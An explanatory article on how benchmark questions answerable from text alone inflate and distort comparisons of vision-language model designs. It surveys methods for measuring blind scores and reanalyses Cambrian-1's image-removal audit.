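# How questions answerable without the image bias comparisons of vision-language model designs

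## Comparing vision-language designs by benchmark scores

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can give it a photograph of a restaurant table and ask how many slices of pizza there are. Developers usually build a VLM by joining an image-processing network to an existing language model, and there are many ways to do this. To find out which works best, researchers train several versions that differ in one part, test them all on the same sets of questions about images, and rank them by average score.

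A vision-language model can answer many benchmark questions without the image, from their wording or from general knowledge, so part of each score measures the language model rather than the component under test.

### The parts of a vision-language model

*Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024) describes a vision-language model as having three parts. The *vision encoder* turns the image into feature vectors, lists of numbers that describe its regions. The *connector* maps those vectors into the input space of the *language backbone*, a language model that processes the mapped vectors together with the question and generates the answer.

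Take the pizza photograph and the encoder that Karamcheti and colleagues used as their default, a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It takes the picture at 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 by 14. That makes 24 rows of 24 patches, and the encoder puts out one feature vector for each of the 576. The language backbone has no use for these vectors as they stand, because its own inputs are embeddings, the vectors it has learned for words and pieces of words. The connector converts each feature vector into one of the same length as an embedding. It is often a very small network; as Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, note, a single linear transformation can be enough. The converted vectors, which researchers call visual tokens, go in front of the embeddings of the question, and the backbone processes the whole sequence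 as if it were one text. With V for the encoder, F for the connector and LM for the backbone:

answer = LM( [ F(V(image)) ; embed(question) ] )

Training adjusts the weights to minimize −log p(answer | image, question), which makes the correct answer more probable. This loss doesn't depend on how the model arrives at the answer. If "2" is the usual answer to questions that begin "How many", a model can lower its loss by learning that pattern, without using the 576 visual tokens.

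Some newer models do not have all three parts. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes encoder-free models, which feed patches of pixels almost directly into the backbone, and models such as Kimi K3, whose developers train the encoder from scratch with the rest of the model. Questions that can be answered without the image bias comparisons of all these models in the same way.

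### Design-space studies

Published VLMs differ in training data, architecture and computing budget, so nobody can trace a difference in score between two of them to a single part. In a *design-space study*, researchers avoid this problem by changing one part of a base model and holding the rest fixed. Each such change is a *design ablation*. They train each variant, test it on several benchmarks (fixed collections of questions with known answers), and rank the variants by their average score across the benchmarks.

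Karamcheti and colleagues first reproduced LLaVA v1.5, a widely used open VLM with a CLIP encoder and the language backbone Vicuna v1.5. Most of their experiments then made what they call "single-step changes" to a common base. They also fixed the random starting weights and the order of the training data. In one experiment they replaced CLIP with SigLIP (also trained on pictures with captions), with DINOv2 (trained on pictures alone), and with a network trained to classify photographs. CLIP and SigLIP performed much better than the other two. However, their training data also included sketches and diagrams from the internet, which the other two encoders' training data lacked, and Karamcheti and colleagues allow that this difference, rather than the captions, might explain the lead.

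The largest recent study of this kind, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026), combined 70 encoders with three small language backbones and trained all 210 resulting models with one recipe. It ranked the models by the unweighted mean of 11 benchmarks. Each backbone had a different best encoder, and the top four models scored between 54.47 and 54.97. Yang and colleagues wanted a statistic that would predict the ranking without training any VLMs, and they treated the mean as the ground truth. A statistic tuned to predict that mean will also predict any part of it that has nothing to do with vision.

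Averaging can hide a difference between designs altogether, whether the average is of benchmark scores or training losses. Brown and colleagues trained every part from scratch, gave each design the same total computation, and averaged the results over 16 benchmarks that Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) had assembled in *Cambrian-1*. Encoder-free models scored lower than models with an encoder, even when the backbone got extra parameters to make up for the missing ones. An earlier study by Shukor and colleagues had found the two designs about equal. Brown and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the earlier study's learning rate, which may have been too low for its encoder, and to its use of a training loss averaged over text, mixed documents and captions, in which the text obscured the signal from vision.

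### Why interpretability researchers want matched families

Interpretability researchers examine and alter a network's internal activations to try to work out what it computes. When they find a mechanism in one VLM, they would like to know whether other designs share it. Comparing two unrelated models is a poor way to find out. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) reports the same set of interventions on the internals of Qwen2.5-VL and then LLaVA-1.5-7B. Effects related to extracting an object's attributes appeared in both models, but those related to picking out a particular object, or relating one object to another, were not significant in LLaVA. The paper's explanation is that the two vision encoders preserve different amounts of spatial detail. This may well be right, but the models also differ in connector, backbone and training data, and any of these could be responsible.

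Krojer and colleagues built a matched family of nine models by training connectors for every combination of three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) and three language backbones (OLMo, Qwen2 and Llama 3), leaving the other weights unchanged. They then tested whether each visual token resembles language as it passes through the backbone, by comparing its vector with those the same backbone produces for words in about three million captions. A token counts as interpretable if GPT-5 judges that any of the five nearest words fits that part of the image. In nearly all nine models, 60–85% of tokens counted as interpretable at every layer.

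An older method compares each visual token with the backbone's fixed table of word embeddings. The share of visual tokens it found interpretable depended on the backbone, at 34–62% for the OLMo models and under 20% for the Qwen2 models. A researcher who had used only this method on a Qwen2 model would have concluded that visual tokens are mostly uninterpretable, with no way to tell that the result was specific to Qwen2 and the method.

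Other findings about model internals do depend on the encoder. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that DINOv2 works much better than CLIP for tying an internal feature to a place in the image, or for steering the model by changing that feature.

Interpretable internals also don't guarantee good performance. In the family that Krojer and colleagues trained, the DINOv2 models wrote much worse captions than the others (4.4 out of 10 on average, against 6.8), although their visual tokens were consistently interpretable as well. Researchers could use both kinds of evidence by looking inside the models ranked in a design-space study for the reason one encoder beat another, but this only makes sense if the difference in score came from vision. It is fairly easy to try, because Karamcheti and colleagues have released all their trained models.

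### Questions that need no image

In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) give two examples of existing benchmark questions that can be answered without the image. Any decent language model can answer "What is the capital of Nebraska?" because the question names the state. They suggest asking instead for the capital of the area highlighted in the image. The second question, "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", contains its own answer.

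A question is *blind-solvable* if a model can answer it correctly more often than chance without the right image. The *chance level* is the score that random guessing would earn, which is 25% when every question has four options, so one correct answer is weak evidence that a question is blind-solvable. Whether a question is blind-solvable also depends on the model. The Nebraska question is not blind-solvable for a model that knows no geography, and as language backbones improve, more questions become blind-solvable even if the benchmark stays the same. Tong and colleagues worry that progress in language models is biasing tests of vision in this way.

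The *blind score* is a model's score on a benchmark when it does not get the right image, and the *vision-blind gap* is the score with the image minus the blind score. Chen and colleagues give the figures needed to work it out for LLaVA-1.5-7B on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and SEED, a broader test of image understanding:

| Benchmark | Chance level | Blind score | Score with the image | Vision-blind gap |
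|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 24.2 | 64.1 | 68.7 | 4.6 |
| SEED | 24.3 | 37.5 | 65.6 | 28.1 |

With the image, the two scores are about three points apart and would look similar on a leaderboard. On ScienceQA, however, LLaVA gets nearly all of its score without the image. This result shows that the image was not necessary for that level of success, but it does not show that LLaVA ignored the image on the questions it could also answer without it.

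Many correct blind answers come from a *language prior*, a tendency to answer from the wording, world knowledge or usual answers instead of the image. The problem was already present in the first large dataset for visual question answering, which Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced in *VQA*, even though they told the people writing the questions to ask only things that required the image. A network that received only the question scored 50.39%, against 57.75% for the version that also received the image, while people scored 40.81% without the picture and 83.30% with it. The question-only network beat people who could not see the picture, which suggests it had learned the dataset's usual answers as well as common sense. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to everything beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. *Yin and Yang*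 (2015) describes a first remedy, in which workers edited clip-art scenes until the answer to a yes/no question flipped. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, extended the idea to photographs and to questions of every kind. They showed workers 24 pictures similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, pairs most questions with two images, so a model without the image must get one of the two wrong. A question-only network trained on the old data scored 48.21% on the old dataset and 41.40% on the new one. Training on the new data raised its score to 43.01%, still far above the 24.04% that comes from answering "yes" every time. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable second picture, often because the exception is rare, as with a banana that is not yellow.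 *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) rearranged the data so that the usual answers in training differed from those in the test. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, call this whole sequence a "cat-and-mouse game". They examined 23 current benchmarks and found only four that gave a model little to gain from the image or the question alone.

Researchers comparing designs take the average benchmark score as evidence about vision, but some of it comes from text and would be there with a much worse encoder. Yang and colleagues' results give an idea of how much. With Qwen2.5 as the backbone, replacing the encoder with the highest average by the one with the lowest reduces the score for captioning photographs from 85.1 to 5.9, which means the model can barely describe a photograph. The score on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, falls from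 47.8 to 9.2. The same change lowers ScienceQA by only 4.8 points (65.5 to 60.7) and MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions, by 4.9 (36.1 to 31.2). Keeping the better encoder but changing the backbone from Qwen3 to SmolLM2, a model of about the same size, lowers ScienceQA by 15.1 points, about three times as much as changing the encoder did. Yet ScienceQA has the same weight in the average as TextVQA.

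These figures are only indirect evidence that questions can be answered without the image. Changing the encoder may make little difference to a benchmark score because the text is enough to answer the questions, or because they need only coarse visual information that even a poor encoder supplies. Distinguishing between these explanations requires running the models without the correct image.

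## Ways to measure what is answerable without the image

A blind score depends on how the researcher withholds the image, which is commonly done in four ways. For a four-option version of the pizza question, the researcher can test Vicuna, LLaVA v1.5's backbone, on its own. The researcher can also test LLaVA itself and either leave out the 576 visual tokens, have the encoder compute them from a gray rectangle, or have it compute them from another question's photograph. All four methods keep the wording and the options but differ in what else they change, and their results on a single benchmark can differ by more than twenty points.

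### Asking the language backbone alone

Testing the backbone by itself takes the least compute of these methods because it doesn't require running a VLM. It mainly detects *knowledge shortcuts*, which are ways to answer without the image by using what the backbone learned in pretraining.

In an early systematic audit of this kind, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen and colleagues gave 22 language models the questions and options from six benchmarks without the images. The benchmarks were MMMU, ScienceQA, SEED, MMBench (a broad test of perception and reasoning), AI2D (questions about school science diagrams) and MathVista (mathematics problems with figures). Google's GeminiPro averaged 41.4% across the six, compared with 18.7% for random guessing. On MMMU it scored 42.9%, nearly twice the 22.1% expected by chance.

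Average accuracy doesn't show which questions are answerable without the image, because a model that only guesses also gets some right. So Chen and colleagues took eight of the stronger models and counted how many answered each question correctly without the image. If at least six did, they counted the question as needing no image. By this rule, 57.2% of ScienceQA questions and 46.2% of AI2D questions need no image. Luck explains very little of this, because eight models guessing independently among four options would produce six or more correct answers on only about 0.4% of questions. *DatBench* (2026) applies the same idea to 27 VLMs, but plots the distribution of how many models answer each question correctly instead of choosing a cutoff. Nearly all 27 models answer a sizable group of AI2D questions correctly from the text alone.

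Chen and colleagues used the same eight models to build MMStar, a benchmark whose questions are meant to require the image. They started with 22,401 questions from the six benchmarks and kept the 11,607 that at most two of the eight models answered correctly. Three experts then chose 1,500 by hand, 250 for each of six abilities, checking that each answer depended on the picture. If all eight models guessed independently, three or more would be right on about a third of four-option questions, so the automatic filter must also have removed many questions that do need the image. That loss was probably acceptable with so many questions to choose from. The best of the 22 language models scored 26.4% on MMStar, against a chance level of 24.6%.

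The lowest-scoring model, Qwen-7B, got 7.2%, far below what guessing would produce. A language model asked about a picture it hasn't been given will often decline to answer or reply in a form that the scoring rules don't recognize, and both count as wrong. Chen and colleagues found that putting two worked examples before each question reduced the problem. With the examples, Qwen1.5-72B's average over the six original benchmarks rose from 26.9% to 43.6%, and its score on SEED rose from 8.8% to 40.7%. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, so a low blind score from a backbone without worked examples is poor evidence that a benchmark needs the image.

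### Leaving the image out of the vision-language model

Multimodal training usually changes the backbone's weights, so the original language model is not quite the one inside the VLM. Removing the visual tokens from the VLM's input tests the updated weights, but the VLM may rarely have had to answer such questions without visual tokens during training.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* that LLaVA without an image performs worse than Vicuna, the language model it is built on. On MMLU and ARC, two sets of exam questions that never had images, Vicuna scored 53.87% and LLaVA 39.77%. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, so refusals can't account for the drop.

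A second experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that missing image tokens lower accuracy even apart from the information lost. On 4,500 questions from the original VQA dataset, LLaVA scored 88.29% with the photograph and 72.30% with a written description instead. The researchers then had an image generator draw a new picture from each description. The new picture could add no information about the photograph beyond the description, but the score rose to 84.36%. If that is typical, testing a model without any image underestimates how many questions it can answer from the text alone.

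In the audit by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, LLaVA without images beat its backbone, Vicuna, on ScienceQA (64.1% to 58.9%) and did at least as well on four of the other five benchmarks. But they scored the written answers, and multimodal training had probably taught LLaVA to give short answers in the expected form. Whether a blind VLM beats its backbone therefore seems to depend on how the answers are scored as well as on the model's knowledge.

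### Multi-modal gain and multi-modal leakage

Chen and colleagues combined three scores into two measures. Let S_v be the VLM's score with images, S_wv its score without them, and S_t the score of its original backbone:

multi-modal gain = S_v − S_wv

multi-modal leakage = max(0, S_wv − S_t)

The gain is the vision-blind gap under another name. The leakage is supposed to show how far test questions slipped into the multimodal training data, on the reasoning that a VLM can hardly beat its own backbone on text alone unless it has met the questions before. Their most striking case is Sphinx-X-MoE, which has the language model Mixtral-8x7B as its backbone. On MMMU the three scores are 44.8, 43.6 and 25.7:

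gain = 44.8 − 43.6 = 1.2

leakage = max(0, 43.6 − 25.7) = 17.9

The gain simply means that the images added about one point. The leakage is much less reliable because it depends on Mixtral's score of 25.7 without worked examples. With two examples, Mixtral scored 35.1, which would cut the leakage to 8.5. The problem is worse for Monkey-Chat on MMStar. It scored 24.8% without images, which is practically chance level and so no sign that it had memorized the test. The formula still gives a leakage of 17.6, because its backbone, Qwen-7B, scored only 7.2%.

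Even a real difference between a VLM's score without images and its backbone's score may not come from leaked questions, since the VLM can also learn ordinary facts from its multimodal training data. The formula also sets negative differences to zero, which hides cases where the VLM scores lower than its backbone. For example, GeminiPro-Vision scored 39.4% on MMMU without the images and its backbone scored 42.9%, so the formula gives a leakage of zero.

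The gain is more useful than the leakage for comparing designs. When every variant in a design-space study starts from the same backbone, they all have the same S_t, so the leakage adds no information beyond the blind scores.

### Blank and noise images

Some VLMs do not run properly without an image. Chen and colleagues had to give GeminiPro-Vision and CogVLM-Chat a plain gray one, so the gains of these two models are not strictly comparable with those of the other 14. A blank image keeps the usual number of visual tokens in their usual place, but a model may still treat it as a picture with nothing in it.

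The way a test removes the image can change its result. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested VLMs that choose an action from a picture of a road. The small model SmolVLM chose the same action as before on 90.3% of frames when a gray rectangle replaced the road, but on only 9.7% when there was no image at all. SmolVLM seems to hardly use the picture in the first test but to depend on it in the second.

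MiniCPM-V 4.5 never repeated its original action when given a blank image, noise or no image, but it did so on 98.6% of frames when given a picture of a different scene. Apparently it had one standard response to any road picture and another to everything else. A blank-image test alone would have made it look like the model in the group that relied most on the image.

Random noise is the usual alternative to a uniform gray image. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that when noise replaced every image, the average score on ordinary, unsurprising questions still exceeded 95%. There is no reason to assume noise is more neutral than gray, so it is safer to try several replacements. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaces the X-ray with no image, a single noise image whose brightness and contrast match the average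 radiograph, and a photograph of a cat. If a model reports the same finding in all three conditions, the choice of replacement can't be the reason.

Damaging the image is a different test from removing it. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLMs both ways. On POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 96% normally and 50%, the chance level, without the image. With three quarters of the picture blacked out, it still scored 81%. The chance-level score without the image rules out a strong language prior as the explanation for the 81%. The remaining quarter, with its hints about the kind of scene, was evidently enough to answer many of the questions.

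### Giving another question's image

Madaan and colleagues reject blanks because they are unlike anything in a model's training data and can set off unpredictable behavior. They replace the image with one from another question in the same benchmark, so the model still gets an ordinary picture and only the link between picture and question is broken. Their procedure has four conditions:

| Condition | Image | Question |
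|---|---|---|
| Normal | right | right |
| Text only | from another item | right |
| Image only | right | from another item |
| Random | from another item | from another item |

The random condition replaces the theoretical chance level with a measured one, which matters because models don't guess evenly among the options and some benchmarks don't have a fixed number of options per question.

Madaan and colleagues applied the procedure to their 23 benchmarks with three Cambrian-1 models of about 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. For the main results they took a majority vote, to reduce the influence of any one model. With the right question and the wrong image, the vote scored higher than in the random condition by 26 points on GQA (questions about everyday photographs), 11.35 on MMMU and 34.94 on AI2D. A benchmark's average can also hide large differences among its questions. In ScienceQA,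 for example, text alone accounted for most of the score on questions for grades 10 to 12.

In their results, the normal score on MMMU rose from 42% with the 8B model to 49% with the 34B model, and the text-only score rose from 35% to 42%. On AI2D the normal score rose from 73% to 80% and the text-only score from 56% to 64%. In both cases the larger model's advantage was about as large with the wrong image as with the right one. On POPE, where text alone is of little use, all three models scored 88% or 89%. The three models differ in backbone family (Llama-3, Vicuna-1.5 and Yi) as well as size, and the 13B model, with the older Vicuna, did worse on MMMU than the 8B one. Most of the gains on MMMU and AI2D seem to come from the backbone, but a benchmark average would credit them to the whole model.

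The disadvantage of using a wrong image is that it supplies wrong evidence. If the pizza question arrives with a photograph of three dogs, a model that looks at the picture may answer "three", even though it would have guessed correctly without a picture. The score then falls below what the text alone would allow. The score can also be too high if the benchmark's pictures are all alike. Another photograph of a pizza may well show the same number of slices, so a model that counts them is recorded as having answered from the text alone.

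### Removing the question instead

The image-only condition revealed a problem that text-only tests miss. On MMBench, the Cambrian-1 models scored 41 points above the random condition when given the right image with a question from another test item. They could do this because the answer options were unchanged. In one example from Madaan and colleagues, the image shows two creatures and the options are "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory". The model picks "symbiotic" even when the question is about the location of a giraffe. Madaan and colleagues found the same weakness in several benchmarks whose designers had worked to remove text shortcuts, including MMStar. There the models scored 34% with the right image and the wrong question, 24% in the random condition, and only 23% with the right question and the wrong image.

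Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, observed this in current models on a new benchmark about Polish culture. While writing the questions, they revised those that models often answered from the image and options alone. The six models or model settings that they tested without the question still got 39.5–56.0% of the multiple-choice items right, compared with 45.3–65.9% with the question.

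This fault is less serious than a text shortcut when comparing vision encoders, because a model that matches a picture to one of four options still uses the picture, and a better encoder should help it do so.

### Why one benchmark gets several blind scores

Estimates of how much of MMMU is answerable without the image can vary widely. The most recent is from *MMGist* (2026), which reports text-only accuracy over eight sampled answers per question. Chance level is about 22%.

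| Method | Model | Blind score on MMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, no worked examples | Qwen1.5-72B | 21.4 |
| Language model alone, two worked examples | Qwen1.5-72B | 42.4 |
| VLM, no image | Sphinx-X-MoE | 43.6 |
| VLM, gray image | GeminiPro-Vision | 39.4 |
| VLM, another question's image | Cambrian-1 8B | 35 |
| VLM, another question's image | Cambrian-1 34B | 42 |
| Text only, eight samples | *MMGist* inspectors | 51.2 |

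Refusals explain the difference between the first two rows, and they are hard to predict. Lan and colleagues added an "unknown" option to yes/no questions. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time when the picture was three-quarters noise, but never when there was no picture. Madaan and colleagues offered GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a "none" option in a few mismatched examples, and both often chose a wrong answer instead, with full confidence. Telling the model in the prompt that the image is missing also makes a difference. Long answers can have the same effect as refusals. In the chest X-ray study, 2,103 answers from Gemma-4-26B without an image hit the ten-token limit before giving a verdict, and the researchers had to generate them again with a higher limit.

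The answer format has at least as large an effect. Kołos and colleagues count a multiple-choice answer as correct only if the model picks the same option in every rotation of the list, which reduces the chance level to 0.38%. Under this rule, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 4.4% without the image, and Qwen3.5-397B in its reasoning mode scored 29.1%. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from 21 benchmarks, including AI2D, ScienceQA and MathVista, and asked the original questions without answer options. A language model graded the free-form answers. Six open models scored 40–69% with the image and 5–9% without it, and Singla and colleagues conclude that hardly any of their questions are answerable from text. Part of the difference from the 46.2% for AI2D must come from their mix of sources, which also includes tests of reading and chart interpretation,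 but without options a model also can't make a lucky pick or rule out implausible answers.

The scoring method can shift all the scores on a benchmark while the gap between scores with the right image and scores without it stays small. On ScienceQA, the Cambrian-1 vote scored 39% with the right image and 37% with a wrong one. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 27 to 30 points higher, both with the image and without it. In both set-ups, the right image added at most five points. A gap measured within one set-up is therefore safer to use than a blind score from another paper.

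Finally, because stronger models solve more questions blind, any verdict about a benchmark is partly a verdict about the models that took it. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, try to separate the two with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. They test each model with both image and text, with only one of them, and with neither. The probability that model i answers question j correctly in condition c is

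P = σ( φ(c) · (a_j ⊙ θ_i − b_j) ), with φ(c) = (1, c_v, c_t, c_v c_t)

Here c_v is 1 if the model gets the image and 0 if not, and c_t is defined the same way for the text. The four numbers in θ_i describe the model's general ability and its abilities to use images, use text and combine the two. The vector a_j describes how strongly the question depends on each ability, and b_j describes how hard the question is. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The fitted values let us estimate how a model of average ability would do on the question in each condition. If that model is much more likely to succeed with the text alone than with the image alone or with neither, the question depends mostly on text.

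The average still depends on which models are in the pool. If all of them are bad at reading charts, the image will appear useless for answering a chart question. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a separate estimate of where the necessary information lies, based on the content of the question and its answer. That estimate also has limits. The evidence for a sidewalk's color may be entirely in the image, but a model can still answer "gray" without it.

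None of these methods trains the model on the benchmark first, so they can miss *statistical shortcuts*, which are regularities in the benchmark's questions and answers. A blind model may learn these regularities only when researchers train it on the test set.

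## What Cambrian-1 found when it removed the images

In *Cambrian-1*, Tong and colleagues trained a family of VLMs partly on questions from the same sources as their benchmarks, then tested the models with and without images. Testing without images is more likely to reveal statistical shortcuts when the models have already trained on similar questions. The researchers used the same family to compare vision encoders, so their test applies directly to the kind of score that a design-space study reports.

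### The audit step by step

Tong and colleagues combined 23 vision encoders with a single language backbone, Vicuna-1.5-7B. Nine of the encoders were trained on images with text, like CLIP, and seven on images alone, like DINOv2. The other seven came from networks built to outline objects, estimate depth, classify images or generate them. The encoders also differed in resolution and in the number of visual tokens they produced per image, which ranged from 196 to 1,024.

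Tong and colleagues first trained only the connector, using 1.2 million captioned images. They then trained the connector and the backbone together on 737,000 instruction examples, which are questions or requests paired with answers. The encoder's weights stayed fixed throughout. Most of the instruction examples came from the LLaVA v1.5 training mix, which includes GQA questions. The team added data on diagrams, documents and charts, including 15,501 examples from AI2D.

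Cambrian-1 ran the benchmarks with and without visual input, averaged each set of scores over the models, and calculated the expected score from random guessing. The paper notes that the instruction data included some text-only examples, so a question without a picture was not a new kind of input. This partly answers the worry, raised by Kim and colleagues' experiments, that a VLM does badly without visual tokens simply because it isn't used to their absence.

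On ScienceQA, MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, the average gap between scores with and without images was under 5 points. Without images, scores on TextVQA and GQA were nearly 40 points above random guessing, while scores on MMVP and the perception part of MME were well below it. Tong and colleagues concluded that performance on the first four benchmarks depends heavily on the language backbone, that TextVQA and GQA have a strong language bias, and that MMVP and MME depend most on the image. Each of these conclusions needs some qualification.

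### Small gaps and weak models

A small gap between scores with and without the image can mean that the text is enough to answer the questions, or that the models were too weak to get much out of the images. The second explanation seems better for MathVista. The models in the encoder comparison mostly scored between 25% and 30% on it with the image, so their scores had little room to fall when the image was removed.

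The tests by Madaan and colleagues help separate the two explanations because they used the finished Cambrian-1 models, which have four encoders each and much more training data. On MathVista, the 8B model scored 48% with the right image and 27% with an image from another question, which is about what the earlier models scored with the right image. The same swap lowered its score by 17 points on AI2D, 7 on MMMU and 3 on ScienceQA. These drops come from swapping images rather than removing them, so they aren't strictly comparable with the audit's. Still, the 21-point drop on MathVista is hard to reconcile with the idea that the benchmark mainly tests the language backbone, while the small drop on ScienceQA is consistent with the audit's original conclusion about that benchmark.

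Averaging over 23 encoders also makes the gaps smaller than they would be for a good encoder, because several of the 23 are nearly useless for a VLM. Every model had the same 7-billion-parameter backbone, which was already modest in 2024, and stronger backbones have since raised blind scores on knowledge benchmarks.

### What a score below guessing means

The way MMVP and MME pair their questions can by itself push scores below chance when the images are removed, so ranking benchmarks by these scores doesn't reliably show which ones are the most visual.

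MMVP has 150 pairs of similar-looking pictures. Both pictures in a pair come with the same question, for example whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed, and the right answers are opposite. The standard rule gives credit only when a model gets both right, and the MMVP scores that Tong and colleagues report fit this rule, since they are all whole multiples of 1/150. Someone tossing a coin for each picture would succeed on a quarter of the pairs:

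P(both right) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%

Unless its output is partly random, a model without the image must get one of the two questions in each pair wrong, as with the paired pictures in VQA v2, so it scores 0%. That is 25 points lower than guessing by coin toss, even though both methods answer half of the individual questions correctly.

MME works in a similar way. Each picture comes with two yes/no questions, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. For each of the ten perception tasks, the usual score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of pictures with both questions correct:

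coin tossing: 10 × (50 + 25) = 750

always "yes": 10 × (50 + 0) = 500

The maximum MME score is 2,000. A blind model that answers "yes" to everything scores 250 points below chance, even though its accuracy is no worse than random guessing. This gap disappears in the results of Madaan and colleagues, who report plain accuracy instead. When given the wrong image, the Cambrian-1 models answered 50–51% of MME questions correctly, which is no worse than chance.

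So a blind score below chance is good evidence that the questions' wording doesn't give the answers away, but it isn't evidence that the benchmark depends more on the images than one with a blind score exactly at chance. It also inflates the vision-blind gap. The VLM with OpenAI's CLIP as its encoder scored 28.66% on MMVP with the images. If its blind score was 0, the gap was almost 29 points, even though the model scored less than 4 points above chance.

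Questions that require the image may also not require good vision. In *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied methods that speed up VLMs by discarding some of the visual tokens. As a baseline, they kept only 64 tokens, chosen at random, and repeated this ten times for every question the model had originally answered correctly. On MME, the model still answered more than 80% of these questions correctly in at least eight of the ten trials. A small part of the visual information was evidently enough for most of them, as with the blacked-out POPE pictures.

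### Sorting the benchmarks into groups

Tong and colleagues also wanted to know which benchmarks measure the same thing. They used principal component analysis, a standard method for summarizing a large table with a few numbers. Here the table has a row for each of the 23 models and a column for each benchmark. If X is this table with each column's average subtracted, the method finds the vectors w that satisfy

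XᵀX w = λw

and keeps those with the largest λ, because they account for the most variation among the models. Every benchmark has one entry in each vector. Plotting the entries of the first two vectors against each other puts benchmarks close together when the same encoders do well on them.

Tong and colleagues read four groups from the plot:

| Group | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| General | MME Perception, MMBench, SEED, GQA |
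| Knowledge | ScienceQA, MMMU, MathVista, AI2D |
| OCR and chart | ChartQA, OCRBench, TextVQA, DocVQA |
| Vision-centric | MMVP, RealWorldQA, CV-Bench |

MMMU correlated only weakly with the other benchmarks, so the plot didn't show which group it belonged to. Tong and colleagues put it in the knowledge group because of the kind of questions it contains. All the models share a backbone, so only the encoders and chance can make their scores differ, and most MMMU scores lay between about 32% and 37%. With 900 questions, the standard error of a score near 34% is about 1.6 points. Much of the variation among encoders on MMMU may therefore be noise, which would help explain the weak correlation.

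Tong and colleagues concluded from the audit and the grouping that most benchmarks do not properly measure vision-centric abilities, and that those that do are very small. MMVP has 300 images, and RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, has 765. A score of 25% on MMVP's 150 pairs has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a lead of a few points for one encoder is weak evidence that it is better. Neither benchmark tested depth properly, and Tong and colleagues built CV-Bench to fill these gaps.

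The finding about size is well supported. The groups can't show how much of a benchmark is answerable without the image, because adding 40 points to every model's score on it would not change the correlations. TextVQA, for example, is grouped with the reading benchmarks despite its high score without images.

### The TextVQA puzzle

A score of about 40% without images is surprisingly high for TextVQA, because general knowledge won't reveal the text on a sign in a particular photograph. When the benchmark was new, *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (2019) reported that a network trained on the questions alone got only 8.09% right, and took this as evidence that the dataset had no significant bias.

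The scores Tong and colleagues' models got with the images are just as odd. The scores below come from a version of the experiment without the first training stage. OCRBench tests reading in many forms, and DocVQA asks about scanned documents.

| Encoder | Original purpose | TextVQA | OCRBench | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (ViT-L) | outlining objects | 42.37 | 2.70 | 9.25 |
| MiDaS 3.0 | estimating depth | 43.19 | 2.60 | 11.24 |
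| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | generating images | 43.14 | 3.10 | 10.40 |
| MAE (ViT-L) | filling in hidden patches | 43.63 | 2.70 | 10.83 |
| OpenAI CLIP | matching pictures and captions | 55.39 | 31.70 | 28.00 |

The first four models can barely read, judging by their OCRBench scores, yet they score above 40% on TextVQA, which asks about text in images. Their TextVQA scores are nearly identical, although their encoders have little in common. Six more models in the same run scored under 5 on OCRBench and between 42 and 45 on TextVQA. Something other than the encoder must account for those 42 points.

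The explanation is almost certainly in the prompt. In an appendix, Tong and colleagues list the wording they used for each benchmark. Their example for TextVQA is the question "what is the time?", followed by a line that begins "Reference OCR tokens" and gives "N, u, g0". These tokens came from a separate optical character recognition (OCR) program, which reads text in images. They are useless in this example, but when the program reads a sign correctly, the backbone may be able to copy the answer from the prompt. The prompts for OCRBench and DocVQA contain no such line.

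Tong and colleagues don't give a separate prompt for the blind run, so we can only infer that the recognized text stayed in the prompt when the image was removed. The numbers fit this inference well. According to *Towards VQA Models That Can Read*, a system that always picked the right item from the recognized text would score 37.12%, and 67.56% if it could also choose from a fixed list of common answers. The first ceiling depends on the quality of the text recognition. *TextOCR* (2021) reports ceilings between 44.98% and 66.90% for three sources of recognized text. A language model can also supply words of its own, so it could score about 40%.

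Choosing the right item is often easy, too. *Multimodal grid features and cell pointers for Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2020) describes a test on a similar dataset in which people did well with only the question and a list of recognized words, without the image. If the question is about a price and the list contains a single number, that number is probably the answer.

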